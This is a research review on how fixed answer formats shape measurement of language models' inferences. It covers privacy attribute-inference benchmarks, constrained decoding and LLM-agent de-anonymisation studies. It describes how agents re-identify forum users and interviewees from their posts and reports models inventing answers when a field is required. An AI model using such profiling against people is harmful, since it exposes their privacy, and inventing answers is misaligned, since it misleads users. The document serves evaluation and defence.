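# Fixed answer formats and what language models can infer in open-ended use

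## What a fixed answer schema records and what it leaves out

Language models can infer things that a text does not state, such as where its writer lives or which line of a program contains a security flaw. Researchers who measure this ability usually fix the answer format in advance. They give the model a list of personal attributes to fill in, check whether it finds one known flaw, or offer four options and accept only one as correct. Fixed formats make answers easier to score and let researchers compare models on equal terms. But the format also determines what can count as an answer, so a score can understate or overstate what the same model infers when people ask it a question without a set format.

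*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with eight fields: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. It introduces the test with a comment that someone might leave on Reddit under a post about commuting. The writer complains of a nasty intersection and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, a city known for the manoeuvre. On the form, that answer fills the location field, and the comment offers little or nothing for the other seven.

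A reader who isn't limited to the form's fields can infer more about the comment's writer. In a hook turn, a driver turning right first pulls to the left and waits for the lights to change, which keeps the tram tracks clear. Most of Melbourne's hook-turn intersections are in or near the city centre, so the writer probably drives to work through the centre, even though trams run there, and does so often enough to resent one junction. This reading is an invented illustration, not a model's output. Someone trying to find the writer would want to know the route as well as the city, but the form has no field for the route.

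### Terms

The eight fields are an answer schema, a fixed set of fields, options or targets that limits either how a model can answer or what the test records of its answer. Closed elicitation asks a model for an answer that must fit an answer schema, while open-ended elicitation asks it to report what it finds or concludes, with no fixed list of answers. Testers can mix the two by letting a model write freely and then recording only the parts that fit their fields.

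The answer key is the set of answers that the test's makers recorded as correct. An unlisted finding is a correct output that is not in the key. For example, if the key for the commuting comment contained only "Melbourne", a correct remark about the route would be an unlisted finding. A volunteered inference is a conclusion that a model states without being asked. If the writer wanted help with a letter of complaint about the intersection, and the model mentioned in passing that the writer must live in Melbourne, that inference would be volunteered, whether or not a key listed it. Re-identification goes further than either, because it means working out which real person an anonymised text is about.

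Precision is the share of a model's stated findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct answers, listed or estimated, that the model found. A model that states a single safe conclusion can have perfect precision and very poor recall. Free answers rarely repeat the wording of an answer key, so testers often have another language model, called a grader model, judge whether they are correct.

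### Four ways to lose a correct inference

This section groups the losses under four headings for convenience. The headings are not an established taxonomy, and a single lost inference can belong under two of them.

Most obviously, a fixed schema leaves out any inference it has no field for. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a system built on GPT-4 profiled Reddit users, and its findings included family matters and personal experiences, which fit none of the eight fields above. Other researchers have chosen a different eight. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what audio models can tell from a person's voice. Their list shares age, sex, education and income with the Reddit test, but the other four entries are weight, health status, social stratum and accent. European data protection law is much broader than either list. As Staab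 and colleagues note, it covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

A required format can keep a model from recording information even when the schema has a field for it. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well models copy facts from long documents into structured records. It ran 210 extractions twice, once with the schema in the prompt and once with the providers' "structured output" modes, which force the output to fit the schema. The share of valid records fell under the enforced modes, partly because each provider supports only some kinds of schema. An invalid record scored zero on every field, however many facts the model had read correctly. With the schema only in the prompt, a model that had trouble could skip a field or leave it empty and still get credit for the rest. The task was extraction, not inference, but an enforced format can keep a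 model from recording its inferences in the same way.

A field can also be too coarse or too fine. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of how models infer sensitive attributes from people's posts, instructs models to give income as exactly one of "Low", "Medium", "High" or "Very High". A model that has worked out a person's salary to within a few thousand dollars can record no more than a model with only a vague impression. A field is too fine when it demands a city and the text supports only a country. *GraphProfiler* avoids this problem by accepting a region or country when the evidence doesn't identify a city.

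Answer keys can also have the wrong level of detail. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), a human annotator judged 96 answers against hierarchies of accepted answers at several levels of detail, then judged them again after checking outside sources. A grader model agreed with 89.6% of the first judgments and 92.7% of the second. Agreement may have risen because the hierarchies lacked some valid broader answers, which the grader model accepted anyway. The difference is only three answers, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

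In the remaining case, a model states an inference at a sensible level of detail, but it counts as an error because the key omits it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question. A response *R* is correct if it belongs to *A*. If the key has only one entry, *a*, then *R* is marked correct only if it means the same as *a*, and any member of *A* with a different meaning is marked wrong.

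Most of the resulting errors come from grading too strictly. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers against reference answers alone produced 71 mistakes. Of these, 66 were too strict, mostly where the references were incomplete, and five were too lenient. A match with the key is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

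### Three ways to gain undeserved credit

Schemas can also inflate a model's score. A familiar example is multiple choice, where the wording of the options may hint at the correct one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model that picked the right option for 41% of the questions in one ten-option test without seeing the questions.

A model can also get credit, less obviously, from base rates. A base rate is how often a guess would be right without evidence from the case at hand. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They filtered out messages in which people described themselves outright and had a model infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the model with weighted F1, which combines precision and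 recall into one number between 0 and 1.

Of the volunteers, 456 (43%) lived in India. Always answering "India" would give an F1 of only 0.26, because the other three countries would each score zero. The model scored 0.86, and most of that is real inference. On gender, the model scored 0.76, but always naming the majority would already give 0.52. On age, the model scored 0.51, compared with 0.23 for always naming the majority.

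A model that beats the majority guess may still be relying on its own assumptions about who does what. Zaman and Garimella found that the model tended to associate technical content with men, and it misclassified half the women in the group as men. The same assumption produces the correct label for a male programmer, and an accuracy score cannot distinguish that label from an inference about him. Testers can estimate how much guessing contributes by removing the evidence. Wang and colleagues give their models empty audio and record the answers. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) subtract the rate at which a reader names a sensitive attribute when the writer of the message had no access to it.

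Required fields make models guess more often, because a model with no evidence must still enter something. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked about the mood of the replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a mood in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a sentiment field. It never invented one when the field's permitted values included "insufficient evidence".

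Every filled field in Usman's test is wrong by design, so a guess can't earn credit, but in an ordinary test some guesses will match the answer key by chance. If a field has four equally common values, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a scorer who counts only correct answers will treat it as knowledge. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* guards against this by allowing "Unknown" and forbidding guesses based on stereotypes, although a model may not follow these instructions.

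### A worked count

An invented example shows how the gains and losses combine. Suppose a text supports 20 true inferences about its writer, and the schema has fields for 5 of them. The completed form contains 4 of those 5. The free answer contains 18 claims, 12 of them true, including 3 of the 4 on the form. Neither answer contains the fifth inference in the schema.

| True inferences | In the schema | Outside the schema | Total |
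|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the text | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| On the form | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| In the free answer | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| In both | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| In at least one | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| In neither | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The free answer has a precision of 12/18, or 67%, and a recall of 12/20, or 60%. Together the two formats find 4 + 12 − 3 = 13 true inferences. The fields leave out nine of the true inferences in the free answer but prompt one that it missed. A field labelled "education" directs the model to a topic it might otherwise skip, so open-ended elicitation can miss inferences that closed elicitation finds.

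The choice of answer key can reverse the result. Against a key that lists only the five inferences in the schema, the form has a recall of 80% and the free answer 60%, so the form appears better. Against all 20 inferences, the form's recall is 20%. Precision also depends on the key. If a grader counts every unlisted finding as an error, the precision of the same free answer drops from 67% to 3/18, or 17%.

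The six false claims still matter, because someone who acted on the free answer would be wrong one time in three. A test that rewarded only the number of true findings would encourage models to make more false claims. The example also assumes a complete list of the inferences that a text supports, which testers seldom have. With real texts, the figure of 20 would usually be an estimate, and recall would be only as accurate as that estimate.

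In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same exam questions in different formats. They rewrote each question, which had a keyed answer, as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and an open question, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in a format when the model got at least two wordings right. GLM4-9B, a fairly small model, solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. It did best on true/false, where it solved 62.6%, and it solved 26.6% in the open format.

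Here too, the model solves more questions across several formats combined than in any one of them, but it gets some of the extra ones right by luck. Someone tossing a coin would get at least two of three true/false items right half the time, so solving a question only in that format may not reflect any knowledge.

### The precedent in survey research

Survey researchers ran into this problem long before language models existed. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, distinguish closed questions, which supply a list of responses, from open questions, which people answer in their own words. They describe an experiment from the 1970s in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked comparable groups what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered an open question, while the other chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of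 being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five options. Many people named pleasant work, good conditions or liking the job, none of which were on the card. The card also changed how often people gave the answers it did contain. "Accomplishment" drew 59.1% of the closed answers, while its nearest equivalent drew 21.3% of the open ones. For advancement, the figures were 17.2% and 1.8%. High income came out almost the same in both versions. Apparent differences between groups also depended on the form. Men chose pay and advancement more often than women did when using the card, but not when answering freely.

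Schuman and Presser built a better card from the open answers, but the new options still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted. They did not conclude that open questions were superior, because they had indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classified people more accurately, and they saw that open questions constrain answers too. In their later book, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), they warn that the phrasing of an open question "can constrain responses in unintended ways" and recommend systematically comparing the two forms while a question is still in development. They also wanted to keep open questions for cases in which the possible answers are too many or too complex to list.

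The parallel with language models is limited because nobody can look up what a person really prefers in a job. These experiments could therefore show that two forms produced different answers, but seldom which answer was right. A model's inference that the writer of the hook-turn comment lives in Melbourne could be checked against where the writer actually lives.

Schuman and Presser's work on missing opinions is a closer parallel to the compulsory field. They asked people about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and about 30% gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as an option, the share fell to 10% or less.

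## How the required format changes the model's answer

When a model must answer in a fixed format, its score depends on both what it could work out and how the format affected its answer. Researchers separate the two by asking the same question about the same input and changing only the format. Most of these experiments use JSON, a text format that puts each piece of information in a named field so a program can read it. Many use maths or logic problems with known solutions, which makes a loss of accuracy easy to measure.

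### Requesting a form and enforcing it

A tester can ask for JSON and describe the fields in the prompt, but the model may still leave one out, add a remark or reply in prose. The tester can instead use software that enforces the format while the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each step it gives every possible token a probability. The software blocks the tokens that would break the format and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again sum to one.

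For example, suppose a model filling in the location field for the commuting comment gives "Melbourne" a probability of 60%, "Sydney" 10%, and "The", which would begin an explanation, 30%. If the field accepts any city, the software blocks "The", and the probability of "Melbourne" rises to 60/70, or 86%. If the field is a menu that includes Sydney but not Melbourne, the software blocks both "Melbourne" and "The", and "Sydney" becomes certain.

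Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of the first case. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without enforcement. At each step along that answer, let *Z* be the share of probability that the form leaves unblocked. With enforcement, the probability of the correct answer becomes

*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

Each *Z* is at most one, so the result is never smaller than *P*. But the proof assumes that the format allows the correct answer, which the menu without Melbourne does not. It also assumes that the model's reasoning is the same whether or not the format is enforced. If the format also constrains the model's written reasoning, accuracy could rise or fall.

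### Which step costs accuracy

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) measured the two steps separately. Three models, with their separate thinking modes off, answered 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in five runs per condition.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
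| JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Effect of request (points) | +4.2 | +5.7 | −3.4 |
| Further effect of enforcement (points) | −1.2 | −4.4 | −25.3 |

Verma counts losses as positive, so the book's range of −5.7 to +3.4 for requesting JSON runs from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing JSON lowered all three models' scores compared with requesting it, although the gpt-oss figure is noisy. Two of the three still scored slightly higher in enforced JSON than in free text, while Llama scored 28.7 points lower.

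Verma concludes that enforcement causes most of the damage, but Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) conclude in *The Format Tax* that most of it comes from requesting a format in the prompt. They tested six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on maths, science and logic questions in four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough.

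Other results also suggest that Llama's 25-point drop is not typical. In experiments on small open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing the format generally matched or beat only requesting it with the same prompt. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B itself on ordering tasks, and its accuracy was 36.0% with enforcement and 31.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in Verma's test may therefore depend on the task, the schema or the software. One possible cause is that the schema had no field where Llama could work through the problem, but Verma's chapter doesn't list the fields.

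Enforcement can also raise a score by giving the model information about the answer. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the answer field accepted exactly four letters. Rules of this kind raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. The field reveals the length of the answer, much as multiple-choice options can reveal its content.

Newer commercial models lost little or nothing when Lee and colleagues requested a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, failed badly when they enforced XML, an older format that marks fields with tags. Its maths accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 86.7% under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly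 in JSON. A model can evidently handle one format well and another badly, so a tester has to check the format actually in use.

### Room to reason before the label

When a form has only a label field, a model must commit to an answer before writing any reasoning, unless it has a separate thinking mode. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested the effect of adding a required free-text reasoning field before the label. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories, according to whether the writer gave a conclusion, a reason or both, and in which order. The labels were made-up words such as "tomil" and "varek", so the models had to rely on definitions in the schema. Lin ran the schema five times with the reasoning field and five times without it.

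The reasoning field raised accuracy from 77.1% to 97.9% for GPT-4.1, from 80.0% to 100% for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off, and from 53.8% to 77.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.6 points with its thinking mode off and 17.5 with it on. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored between 97.9% and 100% with the label alone, so the test can't show whether the field would help them on harder material.

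Lin didn't test free prose, so these gains over a bare form don't show how far the field makes up for the loss a format causes. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) makes that comparison on 100 hard competition maths problems. GPT-4o solved 56.3% when it reasoned freely, 17.0% when the prompt requested JSON with only an answer field, and 58.7% when the JSON also had a reasoning field. GPT-4o's loss here came from having no place to reason, not from JSON itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy with the answer-only form.

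*Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a logic system that uses the same remedy in a more complicated schema, where every step and verdict begins with a reasoning field. The system scored within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. It also differs from ordinary prompting in other ways, so its results are weaker evidence than Fan's comparison.

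Field descriptions can also change an answer, because models treat them as instructions. Lin put the correct category definitions in the prompt but swapped them in the schema's field descriptions. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it was mostly following the wrong definitions. A careless description can therefore cause errors on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly.

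### Large schemas and strict rules

Fan also varied the size of the form. The largest version had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and each step with a check. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90.3% of the problems with a single reasoning field and 55.3% with the largest form. Most of that loss came from a limit on reply length, which cut off about half of the replies. With the limit quadrupled, Haiku solved 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 58.3% to 36.3% even though the limit cut off none of its replies, and raising the limit barely helped.

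At first, the large form didn't lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, which was 93%. When Fan later repeated that condition, the model scored only 60% and 63%, while its results on the other forms stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but the experiment doesn't confirm this, so Sonnet's results are weak evidence that large forms don't lower strong models' scores.

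*ExtractBench*, the document-extraction test from the previous section, used schemas with up to 369 fields. When the schemas were enforced, the number of valid records fell from 107 to 77 out of 210. Most of that drop came from the résumé schema. It had produced 26 valid records when it was only part of the prompt, but all three providers' software rejected it under enforcement, before any model had read a résumé. *ExtractBench* suggests that the inability to skip a field may also have reduced the number of valid records, though no experiment isolated this cause. A model that runs low on space partway through a long list must still fill every mandatory field, and it may reach the length limit before it finishes.

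Enforcing the schema also lowered accuracy in some cases where the software accepted it. On credit agreements, GPT-5 filled 86.9% of the fields correctly with the schema only in the prompt and 70.0% when the software enforced it. *ExtractBench* suggests that following the schema may draw the model's attention away from the document, but it didn't test this, and enforcement sometimes raised accuracy. On research papers, GPT-5.2 went from 6.2% of fields correct to 51.0% with enforcement.

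Strict rules can also lead a program to reject an answer whatever its content. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Amit Verma, 2026), nine OpenAI and Anthropic models made 3,997 attempts to fill schemas that appeared only in the prompt. A checking program rejected 1,126 of these attempts. The most common reason, in 681 cases, was that the model had wrapped its JSON in the punctuation that marks a block of code. One model gave "888_7th_avenue" as the identifier for an address, and the program rejected it because identifiers had to begin with a letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 18 answers rejected for exceeding length limits, and all 18 passed under higher limits with the text unchanged. The study didn't assess whether the rejected answers were right, so some may have been correct.

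### When the input supports no answer

A required field can also make a model give an answer when it should give none. In Usman's *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5 saw a post with no visible replies. It invented a reaction to the post whenever the form required one, but almost never when it answered in prose, and never when the form accepted "insufficient evidence".

The other twelve models behaved quite differently. The table gives the share of trials in which each model invented a reaction.

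| Model | Prose | Form with an option to decline | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus, which had 53 for each form. Haiku scored 0% because it refused in prose all 40 times, not because it completed the form honestly. Opus refused in 39 of its 53 trials. These refusals are accurate, but software that expects JSON can't parse them.

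Only GPT-5.5 fits the simple account that a required field makes an otherwise honest model invent answers. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models already invented reactions in prose, so the form could not make them invent much more, and the option to decline didn't help them much. Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with enforcement, 40 trials each, and made sure that the software allowed them to decline. Two of them declined a total of 12 times, always in the field for how controversial the post was, and none declined to give the sentiment, the themes or the sample quotation.

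A second set of trials shows that the problem was the fixed list of values in a required field, not JSON itself. GPT-5.5 read 20 support tickets that recorded a customer's call but had no transcript. The schema required it to choose the customer's sentiment from a fixed list, and it invented an answer all 20 times. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". When Usman supplied the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every required field correctly in all 20 trials.

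An instruction in the prompt did not replace the option not to answer. Usman told the models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no evidence, but with required fields, GPT-5.5 still invented a reaction in all ten trials. A required field for someone's income or age likewise pushes a model to guess.

A model given the option to decline may also use it when the text does support an answer. That would raise precision but lower recall. A tester who adds the option therefore needs some answerable questions in the same format, to see how many correct answers the model no longer gives.

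### Answering first and formatting later

Models recover much of the lost accuracy when they answer before formatting. Lee and colleagues had their open-weight models answer in free text, then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Compared with answering directly in that format, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two. Fan had GPT-4o-mini reason first, then write JSON in the same reply. It solved 56.7% of the problems this way, compared with 37.4% when it reasoned and wrote JSON at the same time and 59.6% with no required format.

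A reasoning field, a longer reply limit or a second call can restore accuracy, and an option to decline can prevent some invented answers. Losses that disappear with these changes came from how the tester used the form, not from a limit on what the model could work out. None of the changes records an inference that has no field, such as the commuter's route, so a tester who wants to know everything the model inferred also has to keep and score the first answer.

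The largest accuracy losses may not carry over to current models. Llama-3.1-8B is small, GPT-4o-mini is old, and the newer commercial models in Lee and colleagues' study mostly handled requested formats without loss. Fan found a possible accuracy loss for a stronger model on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems when it could answer freely and 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON, but the gap is only seven problems and could be chance. Invented answers remain a concern, because GPT-5.5 was among the most careful models in prose and still filled every required sentiment field.

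## Fixed attribute lists in privacy tests

The choice of fields matters more in privacy tests than in the experiments above, because a person's posts support far more inferences than a maths problem has answers. Much of this research builds on the eight-field Reddit test from 2023. Later researchers have used its fields to score attacks, and some have also used them to decide which details an anonymisation tool should hide.

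### The Reddit test

Staab and colleagues drew a random sample of 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They chose their eight attributes with US census datasets in mind. To protect the users, they labelled the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours. For each attribute they could infer, they recorded a value and rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard the inference had been. They could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases.

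Of the 1,184 values produced, the answer key contains the 1,066 rated at least 3 for certainty ("quite certain"). Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 values, so the key covers about a quarter of them, or an average of about two attributes per person.

The models received the comments without the forum names. The prompt called for reasoning about each attribute, followed by three guesses in order of likelihood. For attributes with set categories, it also listed the options. Only the guesses counted towards the score, so a model could reach a correct conclusion in its reasoning that the test did not record.

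One of the invented comments that Staab and colleagues use to illustrate their data reveals something their form has no field for. The writer says that people in Switzerland finish school at 18 or 19, that he then had to complete "RS" before university, and that he is 23 and still studying. RS is the Swiss army's basic training, which is compulsory only for men, and the label on the comment is "Gender: Male". The form can also record his country, age and level of education, but not his completed military service.

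A program first graded each guess against the answer key, allowing for small differences in spelling. A guess of an exact age counted as correct if it was within five years of the true age. If the guess and the key both gave a range, the overlap had to be at least 75% of the shorter range, so 35–45 didn't match 30–40. When the program found no match for a free-text answer such as a location, GPT-4 judged whether the guess and the key agreed, and a person checked any that still didn't match.

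Staab and colleagues labeled true but vague answers "less precise" rather than wrong. For example, the guess "Ohio" was less precise if the person lived in Cleveland, Ohio. The researchers show how much accuracy would rise if these answers counted as correct, but they don't count them in their headline figures.

GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

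| Attribute | Values in the key | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The overall figure depends on this mix. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that attributes with few possible values, such as gender, are easier to infer than a city or an occupation. Sex makes up 26% of the values in the key. If all eight attributes counted equally, GPT-4's accuracy would be 81%. The three-guess figure also favors attributes with few options, since three guesses will always include the right answer when there are only two.

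Some of GPT-4's errors may be errors in the answer key. A second labeller relabelled about a quarter of the data, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 values that both were quite certain about. Most of the disagreements were about the level of detail, such as Boston versus Massachusetts. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on the 222 agreed values, although these may also have been easier.

### Reusing and lengthening the list

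The models in that test are now old, but researchers still use its format. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts the same prompt and keeps its request for three ranked guesses.

Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit profiles private because they contain real people's data. In 2024 Yukhymenko and colleagues published SynthPAI as a substitute, in which language models play invented people with set profiles. *SPARC* (2026) reports that it contains over 7,800 Reddit-style comments. SynthPAI still uses a list of eight attributes, on which *GraphProfiler* scores 86.7%, within two points of strong methods that read the text directly.

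With invented profiles, testers know the correct answers without exposing anyone. But they choose the list of attributes before the text is written. Comments that a model writes from a short profile can reveal less than a real person's comments, so a synthetic dataset is poorly suited to showing what the list omits.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, lengthened the list to 28 attributes. Their benchmark, SopriBench, consists of 50 invented social media users with 500 posts and 1,569 images. They first studied how people reveal personal information on 318 real accounts, then had a model generate the profiles and plan which attributes each user would reveal. The posts reveal an average of 15.6 attributes per user, almost twice as many as the older list contains. For 63% of the revealed attributes, an observer has to combine clues from several posts. Peng and colleagues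 planted these clues, so the figures don't measure how much ordinary users reveal.

They also replaced right-or-wrong grading with a score for how much an answer exposes. Each prediction gets a value *g* between 0 and 1 for its level of detail, with 0 for a wrong answer. Each revealed attribute has a sensitivity *s* from 1 to 5, which depends on the person's circumstances. The exposure score is

sum of (*g* × *s*) / sum of *s*

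Suppose a user's posts reveal a home address with sensitivity 5 and a hobby with sensitivity 1. A model gets the hobby exactly right but identifies only the city in the address, which scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be 100%, but the exposure score is (0.5 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 6, or about 0.58.

Ordinary accuracy and the exposure score can rank systems differently. Peng and colleagues built a system that checks the evidence for each hypothesis before accepting it. When they removed the check, ordinary accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.74, but the exposure score fell from 0.55 to 0.50. The system got more attributes right, but its correct answers tended to be vaguer or less sensitive. This result supports recording how detailed each answer is, however long the attribute list.

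Even with 28 attributes, a correct prediction that matches none of them does not raise the score. The formula covers only attributes that the posts reveal, so a false claim about any other attribute is not penalized. The score is therefore a form of recall weighted by detail and sensitivity, and a tester would need to measure precision separately.

Another option is to add an open field to the form. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki and Tahara (2026) asked 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan to have the model profile them from their past conversations. The form had 18 items, including the open items "Other" and "Overall inferred profile", and the model could answer "Not applicable". GPT-5.2 Thinking did not infer a place of origin for seven of the 15 people, but it always filled in both open items. The users gave one of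 the top two marks on a six-point scale to 80% of the overall profiles and 60% of the "Other" entries.

These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people can easily agree with a general description of themselves. A model may also write something under "Other" only because the form has a space for it. The pilot does show that a model will write about more than the named attributes when the form allows it.

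Lists also favour short facts. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) tested what models associate with people's names. They chose 50 features from a set of 243, partly because the answers fit into one to three words. They acknowledge that personal data also includes relationships, context and other people's opinions, which rarely have a single correct value. A longer list of short facts would still miss most of these.

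### What remains after hiding eight attributes

None of these studies shows how much the missing attributes matter. The closest test is in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, where Li, Wen and Li (2026) built AURA, a tool that rewrites a transcript to hide who is speaking. They compared a version that hides the eight attributes from the Reddit test with one that also hides details chosen for each transcript.

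The researchers drew their material from 1,250 interviews, published by the AI company Anthropic, in which professionals described how they work with AI. Using an attack that Tianshi Li had published earlier, the researchers looked for transcripts that a model with web search could connect to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. They found 53 such transcripts.

AURA begins with a list of attributes to hide. In the adaptive version, a model with web search adds to the list, for each transcript, details that could identify the speaker. AURA then repeatedly infers the listed attributes from the text and rewrites the passages that reveal them. It then produces several replacements for the altered passages and picks the version that reveals the least. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least useful content.

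Three other models then tried to identify the speakers from the rewritten transcripts. An attempt succeeded if any name the model returned matched the expert-reviewed reference. The table shows how many of the 53 speakers each attacking model identified.

| Model rewriting the text | What it hid | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Eight fixed attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 |
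| GPT-4.1 | Eight plus chosen details | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chosen details only | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Eight fixed attributes | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Eight plus chosen details | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Eight fixed attributes | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Eight plus chosen details | 2 | 7 | 2 |

With GPT-4.1, adding the chosen details reduced the average number of identified speakers from 10.7 to 3.3. Hiding only the chosen details reduced it almost as much, to 4.0. Li and colleagues found that the adaptive list preserved about as much information useful to researchers as the fixed list did (72.0% versus 72.7%), so the improvement did not come simply from removing more content. It depended on which details AURA hid, and the fixed list apparently lacked many of the identifying ones.

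The sample is too small to show how large the effect is. The difference of four people for GPT-5.1 could be chance, but ten against none for Gemini is much harder to explain by chance. The GPT-5.1 result is also weaker evidence because only GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini clearly had no part in choosing the extra details for the GPT-4.1 version.

The gap was also smaller with the two Qwen models. The average fell from 6.0 to 3.7 with the 27B model and from 6.7 to 3.7 with the other. The rewriting models differed mostly in their fixed-list results, even though all three had the same eight attributes to hide. So some speakers may have remained identifiable because GPT-4.1 hid the listed attributes badly, rather than because the list was too short.

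Li and colleagues kept only the 53 transcripts in which a model had already found someone, so these transcripts are not typical. The other 1,197 may contain fewer distinctive details. The experiment also tests a defence, so it bears only indirectly on measurement. It suggests that details outside the eight fields can identify a person, but it doesn't measure how many correct inferences a model makes outside those fields.

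### Identifying people from free text

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested re-identification from the attacker's side, without restricting the clues to a short list of attributes. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had revealed their identities by linking to their LinkedIn pages. A model used each user's posts to summarise their career history, interests and anything else it could infer. The researchers removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers from the summaries, then gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web.

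The agent identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and mostly gave no name for the rest, so its precision was 90%. In the same study, the researchers judged that the agent had correctly identified nine of 33 scientists from the Anthropic interviews. They relied on their judgment because nobody had confirmed the speakers' identities.

A separate experiment compared two ways of matching Hacker News accounts to a fixed pool of LinkedIn profiles. The first relied on structured data and was adapted from an attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The second used language models to extract clues from the posts, search for similar profiles and reason about the most likely matches. At 99% precision, the first method had a recall of 0.1% and the second had a recall of 45.1%.

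Free text accounts for only part of the improvement. When Lermen and colleagues used the search without the reasoning step, recall was 4.4%, so most of the gain came from a model comparing candidates. A model might also be able to do this to some extent with fixed-field profiles. On a harder task, linking users across Reddit's film forums, recall rose only from 0% to 2.8%.

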